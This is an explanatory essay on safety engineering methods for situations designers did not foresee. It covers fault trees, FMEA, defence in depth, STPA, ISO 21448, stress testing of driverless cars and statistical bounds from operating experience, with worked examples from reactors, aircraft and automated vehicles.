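# Designing for unforeseen situations: safety engineering beyond envisioned failure cases

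## How engineers design for the situations they foresee

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems from killing or injuring people, destroying property or damaging the environment. They work on nuclear reactors, aircraft, chemical plants, railways and medical devices, and more recently on driverless cars and other AI systems. In most of their methods, they list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each problem is, and change the design until they judge the remaining danger acceptable.

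The procedure protects against the situations on its list, but nobody can show that the list is complete. A system may therefore meet an unforeseen situation, meaning one that its designers missed, dismissed, underestimated in size, or did not consider in that combination. This matters less for a pump in a locked building, which can meet few surprises, than for a car on public roads or an AI model that works through long tasks on the open internet.

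### Hazards and failure modes

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes a similar definition from the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so fuel without water flowing past it is a hazard. Harm follows only if this condition lasts long enough for the fuel to melt and radioactive material then escapes from the building. The risk depends on how often this happens and how many people it would hurt.

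Any organised procedure for listing hazards and their causes before harm occurs is a hazard analysis. Some procedures run forwards: the analyst assumes that a part has failed and works out what happens next. The best known of these is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which the US armed forces had written into a procedure by 1949. Analysts go through the system part by part, write down each way in which the part can fail (its failure modes) and trace the effects upwards. The result is a long table. One row, for a pump in a reactor's cooling system, might look like this:

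| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on cooling | Effect on reactor | Probability | Sign to operators | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Does not start on demand | Burnt-out motor | Pump B carries the whole load | None while pump B runs | 1 in 1,000 demands | Low-flow alarm | Test the pump monthly |

The table can show that a backup is weaker than it looks. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and the failures are independent, the probability of system failure is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. But amplifiers fail in different ways. In the example, 90% of failures leave the circuit open, which does no harm because the other amplifier takes over. Another 5% are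 short circuits, and a short in either amplifier disables the pair. The last 5% cover 28 other modes, which the analysts also counted as disabling. Each amplifier then contributes 10⁻⁴, and the system fails with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, two hundred times the first answer. Half of that figure comes from the 28 other modes, and is a crude allowance for effects the analysts had not settled one by one.

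An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, because the number of pairs and triples quickly grows too large to analyze in the time available. Vesely and colleagues wrote that for systems of any complexity, identifying all hazards or all failure modes, singly and in combination, becomes "simply impossible". They also warned that a project can turn into filling out the forms.

### A fault tree for loss of cooling

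Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and aircraft makers and the nuclear industry later adopted it. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram, works out what could directly cause it, then what could cause those causes, and usually stops at faults for which failure data exist. Most junctions in the diagram are either OR gates, where any one of the causes underneath is enough, or AND gates, where all of them have to occur together.

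Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other. Both run on the same power supply, which fails once in 100,000 demands. The tree for loss of cooling looks like this:

```
Loss of cooling (OR)
├── Both pumps fail (AND)            10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶
│   ├── Pump A fails on demand       10⁻³
│   └── Pump B fails on demand       10⁻³
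└── Shared power supply fails        10⁻⁵
```

Probabilities multiply at the AND gate and add at the OR gate, minus a correction for both branches failing at once, which is negligible here at about 10⁻¹¹. The probability of losing cooling is therefore 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, or about one in 91,000.

The tree can also reveal weak links without exact figures. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults just sufficient to produce the top event, and this tree has two: failure of both pumps together, and failure of the power supply alone. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the 1981 manual, explains that a cut set with a single member marks a weak link. An engineer who reads this tree will not add a third pump, because it would cut the pump branch from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵, most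 of which comes from the power supply.

The tree in this example omits one cause. Both pumps take in water through the same intake, and drifting weed blocks it once in 10,000 demands. The true probability of losing cooling is therefore 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the calculated figure. A reviewer who checks each line of the tree will find no mistake, because the arithmetic is correct and every number is sensible. Operating experience is also slow to reveal the omission. At one failure in about 9,000 demands, a plant that needs the system once a month would run for some 750 years, on average, before its first loss of cooling.

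Improving the design can make the calculation understate the true failure probability by a larger factor. If the engineers install a second, independent power supply, the power branch falls to 10⁻¹⁰ and the calculated total falls elevenfold, to about 10⁻⁶. The true figure falls by only 9%, from 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and is now about a hundred times the calculated one. Vesely and colleagues made this point with a similar example, in which designers duplicate the parts they have analysed and rarer events outside the boundary of the analysis come to dominate. They had seen naive calculations produce failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. They took such numbers to mean only that the system will fail in some way the analysts left out, and much more often.

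Analysts leave out branches for mundane reasons. One is that they count broken hardware and forget what people do to the system. In another example from the same manual, hardware faults put a system out of action with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per month, while a five-minute maintenance check every month makes it unavailable for about 10⁻⁴ of the time. The check is a problem a hundred times larger, but it would not appear in a tree of component failures. Another reason is that different teams analyse different parts. One of the manual's authors once worked as a draftsman on minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. When someone combined the drawings for one compartment, they showed that a drain from the toilet above would stop the compartment's door from opening properly.

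The analyst's judgement also limits the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that the faults in it are "not exhaustive", since they include only those the analyst considers realistic. Even a complete tree can understate the risk if faults that look independent have a common cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its glossary of risk terms, gives the example of bad fuel oil that stops several emergency diesel generators at once. In the cooling example, suppose that one pump failure in a hundred comes from a maintenance error that disables both pumps. That alone adds 10⁻⁵ to the probability of losing both, ten times the figure that multiplication gave. Analysts look for cut sets made up of identical parts to catch such common causes, so the problem is at least partly foreseen.

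### From one tree to a whole plant

A fault tree shows how one unwanted event can come about. To describe an accident, engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which start from an initiating event and branch at each safety measure according to whether it works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. At the first branch, the cooling system works or fails, and the fault tree gives the probability of failure, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At the second, the containment building holds or leaks. If it leaks in one such accident in a hundred, the worst path has a frequency of 10⁻³ × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, or about once in nine billion years. The blocked intake would make it ten times as frequent. The frequency could be higher still, because multiplying these figures is valid only if whatever stopped the cooling did not affect the building, and an earthquake might damage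 both.

Probabilistic risk assessment links many event trees and fault trees to estimate what can go wrong in an entire plant or spacecraft, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. Because the number of paths is enormous, analysts choose a cut-off frequency and drop those below it. NRC guidance is to set the cut-off low enough that lowering it further barely changes the total. Unlike the omission of the blocked intake, these omissions are deliberate and recorded.

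According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the method has repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that had escaped some of the best safety experts, and it showed how much harm can come from several likely and nearly harmless events occurring together. NASA was late to recognise its value. When a calculation early in the Apollo programme put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back unacceptably low, the agency gave up on such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods.

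Analysts cannot measure what a risk assessment leaves out. The NRC glossary separates three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns values, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent something. Completeness uncertainty concerns whether analysts have found all the accident scenarios that matter, and the NRC says it "cannot be quantified". Some risk analysts do estimate it, either by treating their own doubt about the list of scenarios as a probability or by comparing a programme's early risk estimates with those made after decades of experience. Separate NRC guidance on uncertainty includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which implies that operation will reveal some of what analysis missed.

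### Design limits and layers of defence

Engineers have to decide which of the events on the list the plant must survive, known as the design-basis events. NRC's *Design-basis accident* defines the accidents among them as those that a facility must withstand without losing the equipment that keeps the public safe. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients*, an explainer from a US advocacy group, lists typical design-basis events for a reactor: the largest pipe attached to the reactor vessel breaks, a control rod shoots out of the core, or the biggest circulating pump stops suddenly. Designers test the plan against numerical limits, such as keeping the pressure in the vessel and its pipes below 110% of the design value during milder disturbances.

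A list of postulated accidents covers more than the accidents on it. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that each postulated accident represents a group of events that would put similar loads on the plant and draw a similar response from it. If a valve sticks in a way no one thought of and drains water at the same rate as a small broken pipe, the equipment designed for the broken pipe will handle it. This is the best argument for designing from lists, but it holds only when the unforeseen event has effects similar to those of an event on the list.

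The design envelope is the range of conditions and events that engineers built a system to withstand. The NRC's examples of events beyond it include extremely unlikely earthquakes and aircraft impacts. A system can survive some events outside the envelope because good designs have safety margins. A pressure vessel, for example, can hold a good deal more than the maximum pressure expected in use. The danger is a cliff edge, where a small step past the limit makes the outcome suddenly far worse, as when water rises a few centimetres above the sea wall that had kept a plant dry. IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), training material on the agency's design standard, stresses margins large enough to avoid such edges. For the equipment that forms the last protection against a large or early release of radioactive material, the margins have to hold even for hazards more severe than those in the design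 basis.

Nuclear designers now also consider some accidents that were once left out of the design process. The IAEA classes disturbances expected at least once in a plant's life as anticipated operational occurrences, and rarer events as design-basis accidents. Design extension conditions are accidents too severe for the design basis, which designers analyse using realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions.

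Margins protect a single part or barrier. Defence in depth protects the plant as a whole, by arranging independent layers so that each one comes into play if the previous one fails. The IAEA advisers describe five levels:

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Control and protection systems |
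| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Dedicated safety equipment and procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional equipment, accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

The later levels depend less on the list, since evacuating a town works the same way whether a pipe, a valve or a clump of weed started the accident. Nuclear operators also adopted emergency procedures that start from symptoms, so staff can respond to falling pressure or rising temperature before they know the cause. Much of this came from experience. Early versions of the scheme generally had three levels, and engineers extended it after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The main weakness is that the levels are not always independent. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident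 and also disable the equipment meant to stop it, and the IAEA advisers concede that there is "no guarantee" against conditions worse than the design basis.

For driverless cars and other automated systems, the nearest equivalent of the design envelope is the operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) in which the system is meant to work. A company might confine its cars to the mapped streets of one city, at up to 60 km/h and never in snow. These limits remove whole categories of hazards from the list, but leave everything that can happen on a mapped street on a dry afternoon. And because designers define the domain using conditions they have thought of, it will not exclude a condition they overlooked.

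### Four ways in which a situation can be unforeseen

Engineers use the word "unforeseen" for quite different failures of anticipation. Four are worth separating, and the cooling system can illustrate each of them.

- Never imagined: weed blocks the water intake, and the possibility had not occurred to anyone on the design team.
- Imagined but dismissed: the team discussed an aircraft hitting the pump house and left it out as too improbable.
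- Foreseen in kind but larger than designed for: the team expected floods and built a wall, and the water comes over it, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.
- Foreseen singly but not in combination: the team planned for a failed pump and for a pump under repair, but not for pump A failing while pump B lies in pieces on the workshop floor.

NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses that term for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they "were judged to be too unlikely". Official vocabulary has no equivalent term for the weed, and could hardly have one.

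Sorting these events matters because each kind has a different remedy. Analysts had already considered the dismissed events, so a stricter threshold for dismissal would have kept them in the analysis. More margin helps against events that are larger than expected. To catch combinations, analysts need to look across the boundaries between teams and between parts, and they need more computing power. If no one imagined an event, there is no estimate or threshold to adjust, so protection against it cannot depend on knowing the cause.

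The borders between the four are blurred, though, and people argue about them after accidents. Whether an event was foreseen depends partly on whom you ask. The weed may have surprised the designers even though local fishermen dealt with it every year. It also depends on how specifically the event is described. The list may have included "something blocks the intake" but not "a mass of weed blocks both screens within ten minutes". The same accident then counts as never imagined or as larger than expected, depending on who writes the report.

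### Systems that choose their own actions

These methods all suit a machine with a clear boundary and a fixed job. Vesely and colleagues insisted that an analyst first decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it, and each event in a fault tree either happens or does not. A cooling pump fits this description because it either runs or doesn't, and the same engineers designed the pipes around it.

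The number of possible situations alone makes the method hard to apply in an open environment. Suppose that a stretch of road can vary in 30 yes-or-no respects, such as rain, low sun, roadworks, a cyclist or a faded lane marking. A team could review all 435 pairs of conditions, but not all 2³⁰ (about a billion) full combinations. The list could also grow beyond 30, because other road users change their habits, and some will do things to a driverless car that they would never do to a human driver.

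Situations are harder to foresee when a system chooses its own actions, because those actions help create them. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps, and each leads to a slightly different situation. The system can behave dangerously even when every component works as intended, so an analysis that starts from broken parts will miss these cases. Learned models are harder still to analyse, because nobody writes their behaviour down rule by rule and an engineer cannot go through a neural network part by part, noting how each might fail. Such a model may also receive an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data, and produce an answer with no outward sign of a problem.

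Regulators and armed forces have so far mostly extended the existing safety process to autonomous systems. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the standard requires developers to assess the hazards of autonomy and artificial intelligence within the same system safety work as any others. Few engineers would object to that as a start, since an autonomous machine still has brakes, batteries and wiring that fail in familiar ways. They disagree about what to rely on in situations that the list of hazards leaves out, and there are six main answers.

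- Search more widely for hazards before release, with methods such as systems-theoretic analysis, which looks for unsafe control decisions as well as broken parts.
- Measure how often surprises occur in operation, and let the record decide how far to trust the system.
- Enforce limits while the system runs, with a runtime monitor that overrides the main controller before it leaves a safe region, whatever the cause.
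- Detect that a situation is unfamiliar, so that the system can call for help or switch to a simpler fallback.
- Rely on judgement, in a human operator or in the system itself, to serve the purpose behind the rules where no rule fits.
- Accept that some surprises will get through every other defence, and restrict the system's speed, power or reach so that they can do only limited harm.

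## The case for finding more hazards in advance

One school of safety engineering holds that most surprises come from searching poorly for hazards. On this view, the clues to an accident were usually available during design, but analysts overlooked them because their methods directed them towards broken parts. The best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) claims that her method lets analysts identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that were previously found only in operation.

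### Accidents in which every part works

In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software kept the thrust reversers and other braking systems locked until sensors showed that the plane was on the ground, because using them in the air would be dangerous. The software detected a landing from a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But one side of the aircraft touched down first and the wheels slid over the water, which delayed detection. The reversers did not deploy for nine seconds, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Thomas (2018) pointed out that the software had operated "exactly as designed". Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

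Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents of this kind are becoming more important, while most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on the assumption that accidents begin with a component failure. Software, which does not wear out or stop at random, usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. This happens because the developers either misunderstood the machine it controls or did not plan for one of the machine's possible states. A backup computer running the same program would not have helped at Warsaw, because it would have waited for the same signs.

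Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce them. A controller can be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Every controller issues commands, receives feedback about their effects, and relies on a process model, which is its picture of the system's current state. If that picture is wrong, the controller can issue a disastrous command even when it is working properly.

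Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop and were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets inside, which everyone had believed it would not do, and the reaction produced gas. The liquid in a separation vessel had also risen too high, so a protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas. Nothing showed the operators how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. Although every protective device had worked as designed, pressure then built up faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst.

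The Moerdijk explosion also gives some support to the claim that hazards are missed because people search for them poorly. Early tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants, without an explosion, so the company could have found the danger in its own records. It is less clear whether a better method of analysis would have been enough, because the plant's hazard analysts shared the operators' false belief that the two substances did not react.

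*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's argument to AI, starting from her principle that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". One example is software that predicts crime, where an analysis of the model alone would miss a feedback loop. Developers may remove measurable bias from the model's outputs, but if police already over-patrol certain neighbourhoods, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests can become training data for the next model.

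### STPA step by step

Leveson's method for finding such problems, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. An automated car that has to brake for pedestrians can serve as an example.

The analysts start with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system will not accept. For the car, these might be death or injury and damage to vehicles. Next come the hazards that could lead to those losses. Two are enough here:

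- H1: the car is too close to a pedestrian to avoid a collision at its current speed.
- H2: the car slows so abruptly that traffic behind cannot avoid it.

Neither hazard refers to brakes, cameras or software, because naming a part at this stage makes it easy to overlook causes elsewhere. Each hazard can then be restated as a constraint that prevents it. For example, the car must always keep enough distance from pedestrians to avoid hitting them.

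In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. A simple version for the car has two control loops:

```
Operations staff
   ↓ software updates, permission to drive    ↑ incident reports
Driving software
   ↓ brake command                            ↑ camera, radar, wheel speed
Brakes and car
```

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. For the brake command, they might look like this:

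| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking while a pedestrian is in the car's path | H1 |
| Provided, and unsafe | Full braking on a clear road with a truck close behind | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts one second late for a pedestrian who is stepping out | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends while the pedestrian is still in the lane | H1 |

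Timing has its own row because small delays matter. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, and a one-second delay adds another 14. Context matters as much, since whether full braking is correct or hazardous depends on the situation. Analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, because STPA considers the worst case and assigns no probabilities.

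The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the system could come to issue an unsafe command or fail to carry out a safe one. Suppose the car brakes hard on a wet road and its wheels lock for a moment. The wheel speed sensors read zero, so the software registers the car as stationary and releases the brakes while the car is still sliding towards the pedestrian. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar scenario for the automatic brakes of an aircraft. An FMEA would normally include a row for a broken wheel speed sensor, but here the sensor is working and the reading is correct, because the wheels have stopped turning. The remedy is to require that the software not treat zero wheel speed as proof that the car has stopped unless another measurement agrees.

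The same procedure can cover AI models, because the analyst examines the system around the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes this case for the most advanced models, whose internal workings researchers only partly understand. It also argues that developers cannot be highly confident that they have found every significant risk unless they search systematically. That seems right, although a systematic search alone does not justify that confidence.

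### How STPA compares with older methods

To find hazards, the chemical industry mostly uses the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to Elhosary and Moselhi (2024), it originated with engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in the mid-1960s. A team works through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could stop the flow, what would happen next and what protection exists. The method covers more than broken parts, but because it starts from deviations from the intended design, a team can easily miss a flaw in that design.

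Leveson considers most published comparisons of HAZOP and STPA weak, often because they compared experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. She gives most weight to a 2022 study in which Kamran Jamal and colleagues examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the design did not cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, tripped. The HAZOP team had not identified the need for this cutoff. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, then analysed the same system from information available before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions. Members of both teams had over a decade of experience with their method. The STPA team was less than half the size, took less than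 half the time, and knew the plant less well.

This is good evidence that STPA can uncover flaws in automation that competent people have missed, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. The HAZOP team had already missed the cause of the fire when the STPA team began, so on that test STPA could do no worse than HAZOP. Leveson doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so readers can't tell how many were unnecessary. The study covered only one plant and one accident, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, appears to be one of its authors.

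A comparison by researchers outside Leveson's group found a much smaller difference between the methods. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically, much like the car in the example above. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. After matching the two lists, the researchers counted 30 distinct hazards. FMEA alone found 8 of them. STPA alone found 9 according to the paper's diagram, or 11 according to its table, where two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower ones from FMEA. STPA gave more detail about causes, especially failures of communication between parts, but FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA did.

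These results conflict with Leveson and Thomas's statement that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found. They could reply that many of the "hazards" in the collision study are causes, and that a more skilled team would have found the missing eight. That may be true, but the results that teams of ordinary skill get with a method still matter to anyone who relies on it.

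Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested beginners. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA in turn, on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers then compared the software safety requirements that the groups had written down:

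| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but yielded 36% more requirements, so it produced more per hour. But the students were mostly new to safety analysis, and more requirements do not necessarily prevent more accidents. The two independent studies suggest that engineers with the resources should use STPA together with an older method, because each is likely to find something the other misses.

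### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for carmakers on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise without a fault. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers a camera that works to specification but cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun, and a specification that omits something the car needs to do. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using an assistance system.

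The standard sorts driving scenarios in two ways, by whether the developers know of them and by whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight, for whom the car reliably brakes | A pedestrian against low sun, whom the camera often misses |
| Unknown | An unusual costume that happens to cause no trouble | A reflection on a wet road that hides a pedestrian, which nobody has yet noticed |

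The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazardous scenario, developers can add a radar, change the software or forbid driving in low sun. They have to find an unknown one before they can fix it, for example by driving on public roads, running varied simulations and studying accident reports. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known. Developers can only estimate the size of the unknown hazardous area, however many scenarios they find.

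Some of this exploration can begin before there is a car to test. *Searching for the unknown*, an undated article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a method in which engineers model the sensors, maps and other components of a planned car and calculate how uncertainty in one spreads to the rest. Situations in which many outcomes remain possible are candidates for closer study. The article reports no results, so it is hard to say how well the method works.

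### Breaking the system on purpose

Analysts can find only the hazards they can reason out, so engineers also use robustness testing, which exposes a system to faults, odd inputs and harsh conditions to find where it fails. In fault injection, they create the faults themselves. They might delay a car's speed reading by a fifth of a second, drop every tenth camera image or flip a bit in the computer's memory, and then check whether the car still stops in time. This often exposes problems in the safeguards, which rarely run in normal use. For example, a backup sensor may work, but the program that should switch to it crashes.

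Testers can also corrupt a system's inputs without altering its components. They add increasing amounts of fog, blur, glare or noise to camera images and record the level at which the system starts to miss pedestrians. For ordinary software, they feed in values that should never occur, such as a negative distance or an empty message. These tests show how quickly performance declines outside normal conditions.

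Testers need to know the right answer to check a system's output, but nobody can label the correct response to millions of road scenes. In metamorphic testing, they instead change the input in a way that should not alter the answer, then compare the system's output before and after. If the software brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat, it should brake for the same pedestrian in a blue one. A difference reveals a fault even if nobody knows how hard the car should brake. However, the method misses errors that occur in both cases, so a car that ignores the pedestrian in either coat passes the test.

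Trying changes at random is inefficient when failures are rare. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors and the movements of other people, and looks for the likeliest sequence that ends in failure. If x₁, x₂, …, x_T are the disturbances at successive moments, the program tries to solve:

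maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), subject to the sequence ending in a collision

Here p(x) is the probability of a disturbance given what has happened so far. The program adds the logarithms of these probabilities and gives partial credit for near misses, so that an unsuccessful run can still guide the next one. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian if the pedestrian hesitates and then steps out, which has a probability of 1 in 100, or if the detector loses the pedestrian three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 20 each time, or 1 in 8,000 overall. The program should report the hesitation. Engineers learn which failure to fix first but not the total failure rate, because there may be thousands of less likely paths and because a disturbance missing from the simulator will never appear in the results.

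### The Mcity assessment of Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They combined a list of known situations with a search for unknown ones. They criticise existing standards, including ISO 21448, for relying on predetermined scenarios. That criticism seems overstated, because ISO 21448 also calls for a search for unknown scenarios, though it gives manufacturers a good deal of freedom in how they search.

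The first part, which resembled a driving test, covered 14 competencies, such as turning left across traffic, chosen to represent collision types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. The researchers ran each test case three times, and a single collision meant failure in that competency. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It hit no pedestrians in 150 runs at crosswalks, but it collided in 79% of runs where pedestrians crossed elsewhere. The researchers deliberately chose many risky cases, so these figures are not crash rates for normal driving.

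To estimate such a rate, the researchers ran about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic that included adversarial drivers, who cut in or failed to give way more often than real ones. They then corrected for the extra danger. If the simulator makes a reckless manoeuvre a thousand times as common as in real traffic, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times lower. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result does not establish how safe the robotaxis now carrying passengers are.

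The laps uncovered unsafe behaviour that the testers had not known about, and they describe three examples:

- In a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to avoid a car that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- When it had the right of way, Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes.
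- While turning left on a green light, it stopped in the middle of the junction for a car that was facing a red light, because the part that predicts other cars' movements took no account of traffic signals.

The roundabout fault is the best evidence here for searching more widely, since it depended on a detail that few people would think to include in a list of test scenarios. The junction fault was already in Autoware's manual as a known limitation, so it was new only to the testers. The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception system by giving the software the true positions of other road users, so no number of laps could have revealed a perception failure, such as the cameras missing a pedestrian.

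### Searching only what someone has described

That restriction illustrates the general objection that every search covers only the space its designers described. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical closeness or the spread of fire, so two control loops that look independent on the diagram may run through cables in the same duct. Adding detail to the model helps. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension proposed in the same paper, which also models how developers build a learned system and what its internal functions do. DeepSTPA identified hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. A more detailed model would presumably reveal others. Even a method designed to discover "black swan" events in autonomous systems, by Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2025), still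 produces a finite list of scenarios.

Defenders of STPA can reply that analysts who start from losses do not need a list of causes. In the previous section's reactor example, drifting weed that nobody had anticipated blocked the water intake. An STPA team would begin with the hazard that the fuel lacks cooling water, which is the same whether weed, a burst pipe or a saboteur is responsible. The team would then derive the constraint that the plant must detect any loss of flow and cool the fuel some other way. Engineers who build to that constraint may protect the reactor against weed without anticipating it.

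This is a real advantage over a method that begins with broken parts, but a limited one. The engineers still have to choose the other way of cooling the fuel. If they draw the water from the same bay, the weed may block both intakes, and someone has to think about causes to notice that. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", and any unsafe command probably does fit one of them, but the list of contexts can still be incomplete. With the 30 yes-or-no road conditions from the previous section, the brake command alone has about four billion combinations of type and context, and all of them would leave out a thirty-first condition that nobody thought of.

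The list of losses can be incomplete too. Liu and colleagues mention reports that driverless cars run by Cruise blocked intersections in San Francisco. A team that counted only collisions as losses would have had no reason to treat a safely stopped car as a hazard, even if it blocked an ambulance.

Better tools can close some of these gaps. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check whether any are missing. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models to automate the repetitive parts of the analysis, which could make it practical to analyze larger control structures. Both make it easier to search a diagram thoroughly, but reviewers still cannot tell from a completed analysis how many hazards lie outside the diagram.

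## The case for measuring how often surprises occur

A count of actual harm includes harm from hazards that every analyst missed. If a fleet of cars has driven far enough with few enough deaths, its passengers are safe enough, even if no one can name everything that might have killed them. Insurers do much the same when they base premiums on how often similar drivers have made claims, without listing everything a driver might do wrong. This approach relies on a large amount of operating experience instead of analysts' imagination, and the rarer the harm has to be, the more experience is needed.

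### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

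n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that with no events in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, n miles without an event would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one event and 6.3/n after two.

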